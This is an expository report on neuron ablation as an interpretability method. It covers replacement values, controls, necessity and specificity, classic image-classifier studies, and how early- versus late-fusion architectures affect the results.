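# Neuron ablation as a test of what a model depends on, and how architecture affects the result

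## What an ablation test is, and what early and late fusion mean

Neuron ablation tests which parts of a neural network its performance depends on. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers overwrite one or more of these numbers with a value that doesn't depend on the input, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the results with those of the intact network. If accuracy falls sharply, the network was relying on what they overwrote. The word "ablation" comes from biology, where experimenters remove tissue to learn what it did.

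A unit is any single number that an experimenter can switch off in this way. Researchers have ablated units in image classifiers, language models and models that answer questions about pictures. One claim about picture-and-text models is that late-fusion models, which join a separately trained image encoder to a language model, concentrate their computation in a few units, while early-fusion models, which developers train as one network on images and text together, spread it out. Judging that claim requires being clear about what a fall in accuracy proves and what "spread out" means.

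### Information that nothing uses

An alternative to ablation is to read a network's activations without changing them. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property (a word's part of speech, the number of objects in a picture) from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property. But as Belinkov pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, this correlation doesn't show whether the network uses the property to make its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed such properties from a language model's representations, measured how well the model then predicted words, and found that good probing performance did not mean the model used the property.

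*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three ways a probe can mislead. The information it finds may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Finally, a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example of information that remains in activations after they stop affecting the answer. They trained an image classifier to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The classifier cuts each image into patches and carries a vector of activations for each patch. In the final layers, probes on the patches that held an object recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied those activations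 from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying one object's activations changed the answer from one to two. The likely explanation, which they call preliminary, is that the classifier takes its answer from one summary token, and that by the final layers the network has stopped moving information from the patches to that token.

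Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asked eight models that accept speech and text whether a speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. In the models that did the task reliably enough, they selected the 0.5% of neurons whose firing differed most between the two groups. A simple readout from those neurons separated the groups with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on the main dataset, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. (AUC is the chance that a random impaired speaker scores higher than a random healthy one.) But readouts from randomly chosen neurons did about as well, so these results don't distinguish the selected neurons from the others.

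In one model, Kimi-Audio, ablating a selected set of neurons by setting them to zero changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets of the same size. Three of the five models that qualified for the test showed this effect, and 7 of the 24 selected sets passed the significance criterion.

### Where a neuron sits, and where a hidden dimension sits

Most current language and vision-language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and carries a vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), and each block reads the stream and adds its output back to it. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the equations that Barez and colleagues give for one layer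 come to this:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block handles each token separately, and in most recent models it has this form:

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The gate and up projections each turn the stream vector into a longer list of numbers. The function σ pushes negative gate values towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down projection then turns the products back into a vector as wide as the stream. Older models have no gate. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-2, which uses the block without a gate, as well as Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, which use the gated block.

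A neuron is one entry in the long list. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines it as one coordinate of the input to the down projection. Zhao and colleagues intervene slightly earlier, on the gate's output. Setting that output to zero also makes its product with the up projection's output zero, so the two interventions have the same effect. With any other replacement value, the effects would differ because the up projection's output would still vary with the input.

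A hidden dimension is one coordinate of the residual stream. Some papers also call these dimensions neurons, which causes a lot of confusion because the two differ in number and in what happens when someone switches them off. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, has 28 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 229,376 in all. Its residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, which run through the whole model.

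Each neuron in a layer adds one vector to the residual stream, equal to its activation times a fixed column of the down projection. Switching the neuron off removes that vector, which shifts most hidden dimensions a little and leaves the contributions of other neurons and layers in place.

Zeroing a hidden dimension at some layer removes everything that the input embedding and earlier blocks have added to that coordinate, and every later block works from the altered value. Later blocks can add to the coordinate again, so an experimenter has to state whether the ablation applies at one layer or at all of them. Normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its overall size, so zeroing a coordinate that holds a very large number also enlarges all the others. A fall in accuracy could then come from the lost coordinate or from the changed scale.

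Whether test sentences appear alone or after a priming text can change which ablation lowers accuracy more. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), zeroing selected attention and feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy by about 3% when the sentences appeared alone, more than zeroing selected hidden states did. When a priming text came first, zeroing the hidden states had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by nearly 5%.

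### The test as a procedure

The test itself is short.

1. Choose a set of units S, preferably with data other than the test items.
2. Choose a replacement value v, and the token positions at which to apply it.
3. Run the intact model M on the test items and record its performance.
4. Run the same items with S set to v, and let everything downstream compute normally.
5. Subtract: drop(S) = performance(M) − performance(M with S set to v).
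6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with randomly chosen units that match S in number and, ideally, in layer and activation size.

Step 6 matters because removing almost anything does some damage. Suppose ablating S lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 percentage points. If ablating matched random units lowers it to 52%, the choice of S accounts for only 2 of those points. If ablating the random units leaves accuracy at 79%, the choice accounts for 29. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) includes this control in its measure, which is accuracy under the control minus accuracy under the ablation, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The two cases would score 0.03 and 0.36.

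Matching on number alone is a weak control, because a rule that picks units by how they fire tends to pick active ones, and overwriting an active unit disturbs the network more than overwriting a less active one. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew 20 random sets matched on the number of neurons in each layer, and then, for their eight strongest results, 20 more matched on how often and how strongly the neurons fired. Six of the eight results held under the stricter comparison.

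Four replacement values are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it took on some other input.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), sets it to the constant that harms the model least, which they find by gradient descent.

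In all four, the new value carries no information about the current input, provided that the experimenter draws the other input independently. But they remove different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that zero is an arbitrary point, while a mean or a resampled value keeps whatever is constant across the inputs and deletes only what varies. The four can give quite different drops for the same units, so a reported drop means little unless the experimenter also reports v.

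Studies differ just as much in which token positions they intervene on. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* intervenes only on the last token of the prompt, while *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* intervenes on every token except the first. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six such choices and found that no two matched on all six.

Performance can also be measured by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. This is a finer measure than accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes. An ablation can shrink this gap on every question the model answers correctly without lowering accuracy.

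### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A drop much larger than the control's is evidence that S was necessary on these items, with this prompt and the rest of the network intact. The same units may be dispensable on other items, or after another part of the network has changed.

To test sufficiency instead, the experimenter keeps S, ablates everything outside it, and measures how much of the performance remains. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. For example, if a network answers correctly whenever unit A or unit B is active, each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary. Ablating one of them doesn't reduce performance, and only joint ablation, switching off both at the same time, shows that the network depends on them. If the network instead needs A and B together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

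*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports both tests on the set of neurons shared by arithmetic in symbols, words and code. Ablating this set quickly degraded the arithmetic, while ablating an equally large random set had little effect. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer restored nearly full performance in addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. The sufficiency holds only within the feed-forward blocks of the late layers, so the result does not show that a few hundred neurons can do arithmetic on their own.

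Specificity is whether S matters for one task in particular. Ablating S can damage a task simply because every task needs S, just as cutting the power to a house stops the kettle. Li and Subramani measured specificity across five language models and six tasks. For each task, they found the important components, either whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks or single neurons. They then compared the damage from ablating those components with the damage from ablating the ones found for the other tasks. With the first of two methods for finding components, the difference was 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks, which were necessary mostly because every task needed them, and 29.4 points for single neurons. The second method gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons. The exception was the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something,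 where ablating the neurons that the method had picked left accuracy unchanged.

Barez and colleagues define specificity differently, as the effect of ablating S on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on all the tasks tested. If ablating S lowers performance by 30 points on the target task and 10 on each of two other tasks, the score is 30/50, or 0.6. This score measures whether ablating S damages only the target task, while Li and Subramani's comparison measures whether ablating other units would damage that task too. A set of units could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

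A drop near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. The model may not use S, or other units may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng discuss this second possibility in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), where removing two redundant parts one at a time suggests that neither matters, even though removing both shows that they do. Later layers can also change their output in response to the ablation and hide part of the drop, which researchers call self-repair.

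### Following an image from pixels to answer

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained early-fusion and late-fusion models on images and text under comparable conditions. They cut each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 588 numbers.

In the early-fusion models, a single linear layer turns each image patch's list of numbers into a vector as wide as the residual stream (2,208 numbers in the model with 1.63 billion parameters). These vectors then enter the same transformer as the text. From the first layer on, attention can mix image and text, and the same feed-forward neurons process both nearly raw pixels and words. After 24 layers, the model predicts the next word of its answer.

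In their late-fusion models, the image patches first pass through an image encoder, a 24-layer transformer that combines information across patches without any text. The encoder's output vectors then enter a second 24-layer transformer, the language model, together with the text.

Shukor and colleagues define early fusion as image and text interacting from the beginning, with almost no parameters reserved for either one. Late fusion delays that interaction to deeper layers, typically after separate components have processed each input. A native multimodal model is one that developers train from scratch on all its kinds of input at once, without a pretrained language model or image encoder. "Native" therefore refers to a model's training and "fusion" to its architecture, and the late-fusion models in the study are native too.

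"Late fusion" usually refers to a model whose developers trained an image encoder separately, often on matching pictures with captions, before joining it to a language model. This report uses the term in that sense from here on. Some models built as a single transformer are awkward to label because they also contain a pretrained part, a tokenizer that converts images into discrete codes.

Shukor and colleagues compared 457 trained models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. As the amount of computation (C) increased, prediction error fell at almost the same rate for both designs, in proportion to C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, and the best late-fusion model for a given amount of computation needed more parameters. After further training on question answering, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged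 47.6% accuracy with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion.

The result applies to models trained from scratch. When the researchers started both designs from pretrained parts, early fusion needed longer training to catch up with late fusion on text and on documents that mix text with images, and it had more trouble doing so on image captions.

These results don't show where either design does its computation, since two models can predict equally well with very different internals. The closest evidence comes from an early-fusion variant in which each layer has eight alternative feed-forward blocks and a learned router sends tokens to them. Many blocks came to handle mainly image tokens or mainly text tokens, most clearly in the early and final layers. Training one network on both images and text evidently does not guarantee that every part of it works on both. However, the researchers only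 recorded which tokens went to which blocks and did no ablations.

A fair test of the claim about concentration would also need to separate the effect of architecture from that of training history. Shukor and colleagues did this by varying the architecture and training everything from scratch. A comparison between a typical late-fusion model and an early-fusion one varies both together, and usually the data as well. The test would also need to account for where units are ablated. If an experimenter switches off units only in the language model, the test covers all of an early-fusion model's layers but leaves out the late-fusion model's encoder, which does much of the image processing.

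### Three meanings of "distributed"

A model's computation can be spread over many units, layers or token positions, and it can be spread out in one of these ways but concentrated in another.

For units, one should measure how the drop grows as S gets larger. If ablating five units ruins the model and ablating random sets of five does nothing, the model depends on very few units. If the drop grows slowly over thousands of units, the dependence is spread out. Percentages can mislead, because the 0.5% of neurons that Zhao and colleagues ablated would be 1,750 neurons in a language model with 350,000. They also found that information about the speaker was available almost everywhere but control over the answer was not, a difference that the word "distributed" tends to obscure.

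A small group of neurons can still be spread across many layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes nine neurons for choosing between "there is" and "there are", each in a different layer, from layer 0 to layer 29. It also describes seven neurons for copying text from the prompt, which are in four layers between 23 and 27. Both counts exclude the "always on" neurons that the experimenters kept active throughout. Ablating one layer at a time would reveal the copying neurons more easily than the grammatical ones.

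Each unit has a separate activation at every token. An image of 256 patches, for example, gives 256 values of the same hidden dimension at the same layer, and the model may depend on all of them or on only one. Experimenters can test this by ablating the same units at only some positions. When Zhao and colleagues did so, most of the influence lay before the final position, where the model gives its answer. With lettered answer options, the influence was strongest at the question and options that followed the recording or transcript. Huang and Chang's counting model depended on the patches in the early and middle layers and on the summary token in the last layers. Many experiments ablate a few hidden dimensions at every token, which can show whether the model's dependence is concentrated in a few units but cannot detect a shift between positions.

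## The first tests, on image classifiers

Earlier studies of image classifiers had found units that respond mainly to one kind of object, such as cats, and used them to explain how the networks work. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used ablation to check whether the networks depended on those units.

Most of the networks were convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. In these experiments a "unit" is usually a whole feature map, so ablating one overwrites every position in the grid.

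### Networks that memorise

A network can reach near-perfect accuracy on training images with shuffled labels, but only by memorising each image's label. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) expected a memorising network to use more of its capacity, and so to lose more accuracy when they removed units at random.

They trained three kinds of network:

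- a fully connected network with two hidden layers, on the handwritten digits of MNIST
- an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
- a 50-layer convolutional network called a ResNet, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes

For each network, they prepared training sets with different fractions of the labels shuffled. They then set increasing numbers of units to zero, in ten random orders, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. They ablated units in every layer of the MNIST network, but only feature maps in the last three layers of the other two. They measured accuracy on the training images because nothing learned from random labels helps classify new images.

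All the curves start near 100% and end at chance. The networks trained on shuffled labels lose accuracy sooner, although more shuffling does not always lead to an earlier fall.

Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore give quite different ablation curves, which is a problem when comparing two architectures using one trained model of each.

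### Do selective units matter more?

To find out whether the cat-like units were the important ones, Morcos and colleagues gave every unit a class-selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on every other class scores 0.5.

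They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's index with the increase in the network's test loss, a measure of prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network, which is close to zero. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so more selective units tended to matter less there, mostly because of the early layers. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

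Part of the problem is that the index compares averages, so a unit that fires for one cat picture in a hundred and for nothing else scores a perfect 1, though it would be useless for detecting cats. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and concluded that this index gives misleadingly high values. The most selective units missed many images of their class, fired for many images of other classes, or both.

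Comparing units from different layers causes another problem. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied small fully connected networks using their own measure of selectivity. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked all of a network's units together, as Morcos had found, but when they ranked units within each layer, removing the most selective ones generally did the most damage. They attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Later layers have more selective units but also more redundancy, so removing a selective unit from them often does little damage.

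This correction is limited, because the layer-by-layer pattern did not hold clearly in networks trained with batch normalisation, a rescaling step that Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. They had also looked at the layers of those networks separately and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers.

How active a unit is also affects how much damage ablating it does. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of four large classifiers into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activity. In all four, ablating the group highest on both pushed the correct answer furthest down the model's ranking. Selectivity alone was only weakly related to the damage.

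### What an average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that the earlier result depended on measuring overall performance. They trained AlexNet on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and ablated units one at a time. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

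Both can be true because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A fall of 23 points in one class adds only 0.06 points to the overall drop.

The bed unit was not unusual. Ablating any single unit in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. In the last convolutional layer, however, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated, and the largest drop was 50 points.

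Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of units, then ablated those coordinates instead. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than they did under unit ablation. Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos about how selectivity relates to overall accuracy, but found that ablating more selective units caused larger drops in the class they affected most.

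Removing a small group of units did far more damage than removing one. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit's removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a stricter version of this test. They ranked units on training images, then measured the damage from removing them on different images. They used VGG-16, a larger classifier also trained on Places, and tested how well it could tell one kind of scene, such as ski resorts, from all the rest. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task.

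| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Those 20 units were both necessary and, within that layer, nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The overall accuracy of 52.6% does not show that the network has lost this ability. Results were similar when the test was repeated for every class, with removal of a class's 20 most important units lowering accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

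How much accuracy falls when one unit is removed also depends on the network's spare capacity. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units, and removing one unit lowered its overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Removing two units together tended to lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, which suggests that some units could compensate for the loss of others. Some ablations improved accuracy on a particular class. One lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

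When neurons are redundant, a layer can also seem to depend on them more in one test than in another. Amjad and colleagues studied a network with 500 neurons in its last hidden layer. They had to ablate about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons in that layer to destroy the network's ability to classify, but 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

### Networks trained to do without selective units

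Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to relying on single-unit ablation at all. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present. A large drop in accuracy shows that this network relies on the unit, but a different network might have learned the task without a similar unit. If the drop is small, the reason may only be that other units do the same job.

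They therefore changed what the networks learned. The selectivity index is differentiable, so they could add it to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The architecture and data stay the same across settings, with 20 networks trained at each.

In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in the unpenalised network. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% in ResNet18.

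Training with the penalty might spread a selective signal over several units instead of removing it, so that no single unit looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity and found that the penalty had lowered that combination's selectivity too.

These results don't contradict the finding about the bed unit. That particular AlexNet depended on the unit to recognise youth hostels, but another network of the same design might learn to recognise them differently.

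*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) later qualified the conclusion that networks don't need to learn selective units. The researchers followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then fell, except in the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity lowered final accuracy when applied throughout training, but did little harm when introduced after the first epoch. When the researchers lifted the early penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered. In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random, again except in the last group of layers. The researchers conclude that many selective units are left over from a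 stage when the network needed them.

### Batch normalisation and dropout

The same early papers contain the first controlled evidence that design and training choices change ablation results. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training, using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. Dropout silences a random fraction of units at each training step, a kind of ablation that the network can adapt to.

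Morcos and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalisation and four without, and ablated feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalisation consistently kept their accuracy through more ablations. Their units were also less selective but carried more information about the class overall, so a typical unit carried a little information about several classes instead of a lot about one.

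Zhou and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. When they added batch normalisation to the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, its accuracy on Places stayed about the same, but ablating a single unit caused a smaller drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. The smaller drop can't simply be a result of one network being better at the task. It could partly be a result of scale, because batch normalisation changes how large the activations are, and so how much setting one to zero disturbs the network.

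Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout, silencing 10%, 20% or 30% of units during training, on either correct or shuffled labels. Accuracy barely fell until they had ablated about the same fraction of units as dropout had silenced. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster, while those trained on correct labels were similarly robust at all three dropout rates. The researchers attribute this to memorising networks making only enough copies of their information to survive dropout.

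*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) indirectly supports the idea of copying. It reports that dropout reduced the estimated number of distinct features in small networks by up to half, most sharply in narrow ones. Copies would have this effect if they took up room that other features could have used.

Dropout can also move a network's dependence to another layer. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the largest drops in class accuracy from ablating single units there became much smaller. But the drops became larger in the layer before it, and overall accuracy was 2 points lower. Someone who ablated only the last convolutional layer would have missed the increase in the earlier layer and concluded that dropout had spread the computation out.

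These experiments changed one feature of a network and kept its basic layout and data the same. Ready-made late-fusion and early-fusion models usually differ in several ways, so a difference in their ablation curves might come from a feature like the ones tested here rather than from the type of fusion.

### What carries over to transformers

The point about averages also applies to other models. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) describes removing feed-forward neurons from a vision transformer until accuracy on one class fell by half. Accuracy on related classes also fell, and fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to decline together. When the target was an 80% fall, the damage was much less specific to the chosen class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that ablating class-specific neurons in an audio model affected those classes more than ablating random neurons did. The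 average score on a multimodal benchmark with many kinds of question could hide a lost ability in the same way as an average over the 365 scenes.

The batch-normalisation result is harder to apply to language transformers, which generally use layer normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages, so ablating a unit doesn't change the scaling. Layer normalisation recalculates the scale for each token on every run, so an ablation can change it, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) notes for GPT-2 small.

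In the nearest equivalent experiment, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in prediction error. The "confidence neurons" were inactive in the altered models. A neuron's role in a transformer can therefore depend on the normalisation around it, but the experiment doesn't show whether layer normalisation makes a model depend more or less on a few units.

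Dropout probably explains little about current language models. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 10%, but more recent open models such as LLaMA have no reported dropout. They trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the models without it performed better. One of two editing methods also changed stored facts more successfully in BERT models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, which would fit the MNIST results, but they tested this by editing, not ablation.

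A transformer also doesn't need dropout to withstand damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a language model, trained without any dropout, in which a later attention layer partly compensated when the experimenters ablated an earlier one.

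## The same neurons removed in different ways

Most of the image-classifier experiments set units to zero. Another replacement value might give a different result, depending on how much of a unit's activation stays constant across inputs.

### A constant and its variation

Suppose that a unit's activation, *a*, averages 10 over a set of questions, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model's margin, its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, is

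margin = 0.4*a* − 3

On an average question the margin is +1, so the model answers correctly. It answers wrongly only when *a* falls below 7.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the activations follow a bell curve, that happens on about 6 questions in 1,000.

| What replaces *a* | Margin | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | averages +1 | 0.6% |
| Its mean, 10 | +1 on every question | none |
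| Its value on another question | averages +1 | 0.6% |
| Zero | −3 on every question | all |

Mean ablation and resampling remove all the information the unit carried about the particular question, and accuracy barely changes. Zero ablation removes that information too, along with a constant contribution of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which a fixed bias of 4 could replace. Accuracy drops under zero ablation because the model needs that constant, so the drop is not evidence that the unit helps distinguish one question from another.

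The gap is widest for units with large, steady activations. Hidden dimensions with massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, are an extreme case.

The methods give the same result when a unit does encode the answer. Suppose *a* is +5 whenever option A is right and −5 whenever option B is right, equally often, and the model chooses by the sign. The mean is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set *a* to 0, and the model can only guess. Resampling gives *a* the wrong sign half the time. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% with any of these methods.

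### Ten questions about capital cities

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz found a group of neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, that behave much like the constant. Yavuz gave the model ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. For each question, Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two of the model's layers, one at a time, then formed a group from the six neurons with the largest measured effect and the next six according to a gradient-based estimate.

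Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% at most. Mean ablation had no effect either. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their own averages by only 0.12, so these methods barely changed them. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, which would be unlikely if it carried the name of a particular capital.

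Zeroing a neuron that contributes the same amount to every question does the same damage on all of them. Damage that transfers to new questions is usually evidence that a group of neurons helps compute the answers, but here it is equally consistent with the neurons contributing a constant.

The neurons may still carry more general information. Every replacement value came from another capital question in the same two-option format, so resampling would have preserved any response to the format. Replacing the neurons' values with their averages over ordinary text might have lowered the margin.

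Accuracy would have missed the effect, because in a pilot run no subset of the 12 neurons even halved the margin.

### Questions with a step in the middle

Yavuz's second experiment used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but reaching it requires first identifying Simba as the main character. If an intervention makes the model answer "Simba", that wrong answer is a clue to what the intervention changed.

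Yavuz wrote 20 such questions for three models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model got almost every individual fact right but combined the facts correctly on only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions. After Yavuz excluded the questions that a model could not answer with a clear enough margin, 32 model-question pairs remained.

For each one, Yavuz chose a group of 12 neurons that lowered the margin when zeroed. Yavuz chose a second group of 12 by patching, which overwrites neurons with their activations from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Unlike ablation, patching deliberately inserts particular content.

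Patching the second group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of the 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never did.

Zeroing and resampling now did similar damage. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing the first group of neurons reduced the margin by 131%, and giving them their values from an unrelated question reduced it by 137%. A reduction above 100% means that the model ranks the wrong answer above the correct one. These estimates are rough because they come from 11 questions, but they are very different from the capital-city result.

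Despite this agreement, the two methods may have removed different things. An activation recorded during a question about Madrid may do damage in a question about *The Lion King* by bringing in the wrong content. Patching the second group from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the patching effect was disruption that did not require the matching intermediate answer.

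The models' wrong answers also depended on how the neurons were removed. When asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered Italy. After patching, it began to write about Leonardo da Vinci, and after zeroing, it answered France. Across all the questions, patching raised the score of the intermediate answer by about as much as it lowered the score of the right one, while zeroing mainly lowered the right answer's score.

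### Other neurons that would have done the job

Yavuz measured the effect of patching each of the 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of a set of 12 neurons, to see how many of the 12 were needed and whether others could replace them.

Changing the preferred answer rarely required removing all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For other questions, one or two neurons were sometimes enough. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz removed more neurons, and a subset's effect was usually about four-fifths of the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

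In 17 of the 28 cases where ablating the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the intact model's margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight, but the direction makes sense because a small margin is easy to overturn and many different sets of neurons can do it. How unique a group of neurons looks therefore depends partly on how confident the model was before ablation.

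The patched groups also had an effect tied to particular content, unlike the capital-city neurons. Subsets that strongly affected one wording of a question strongly affected other wordings too, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On a different two-step question, the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question.

These counts apply only within the 12 neurons Yavuz selected. Yavuz chose them mostly for their individual effects, so the selection would miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also drew just one random group per question as a control.

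### The least harmful constant

Whatever value an experimenter substitutes for a neuron's activation, later layers may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The output can then get worse because the combination is unusual, even if the model did not need the removed information. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

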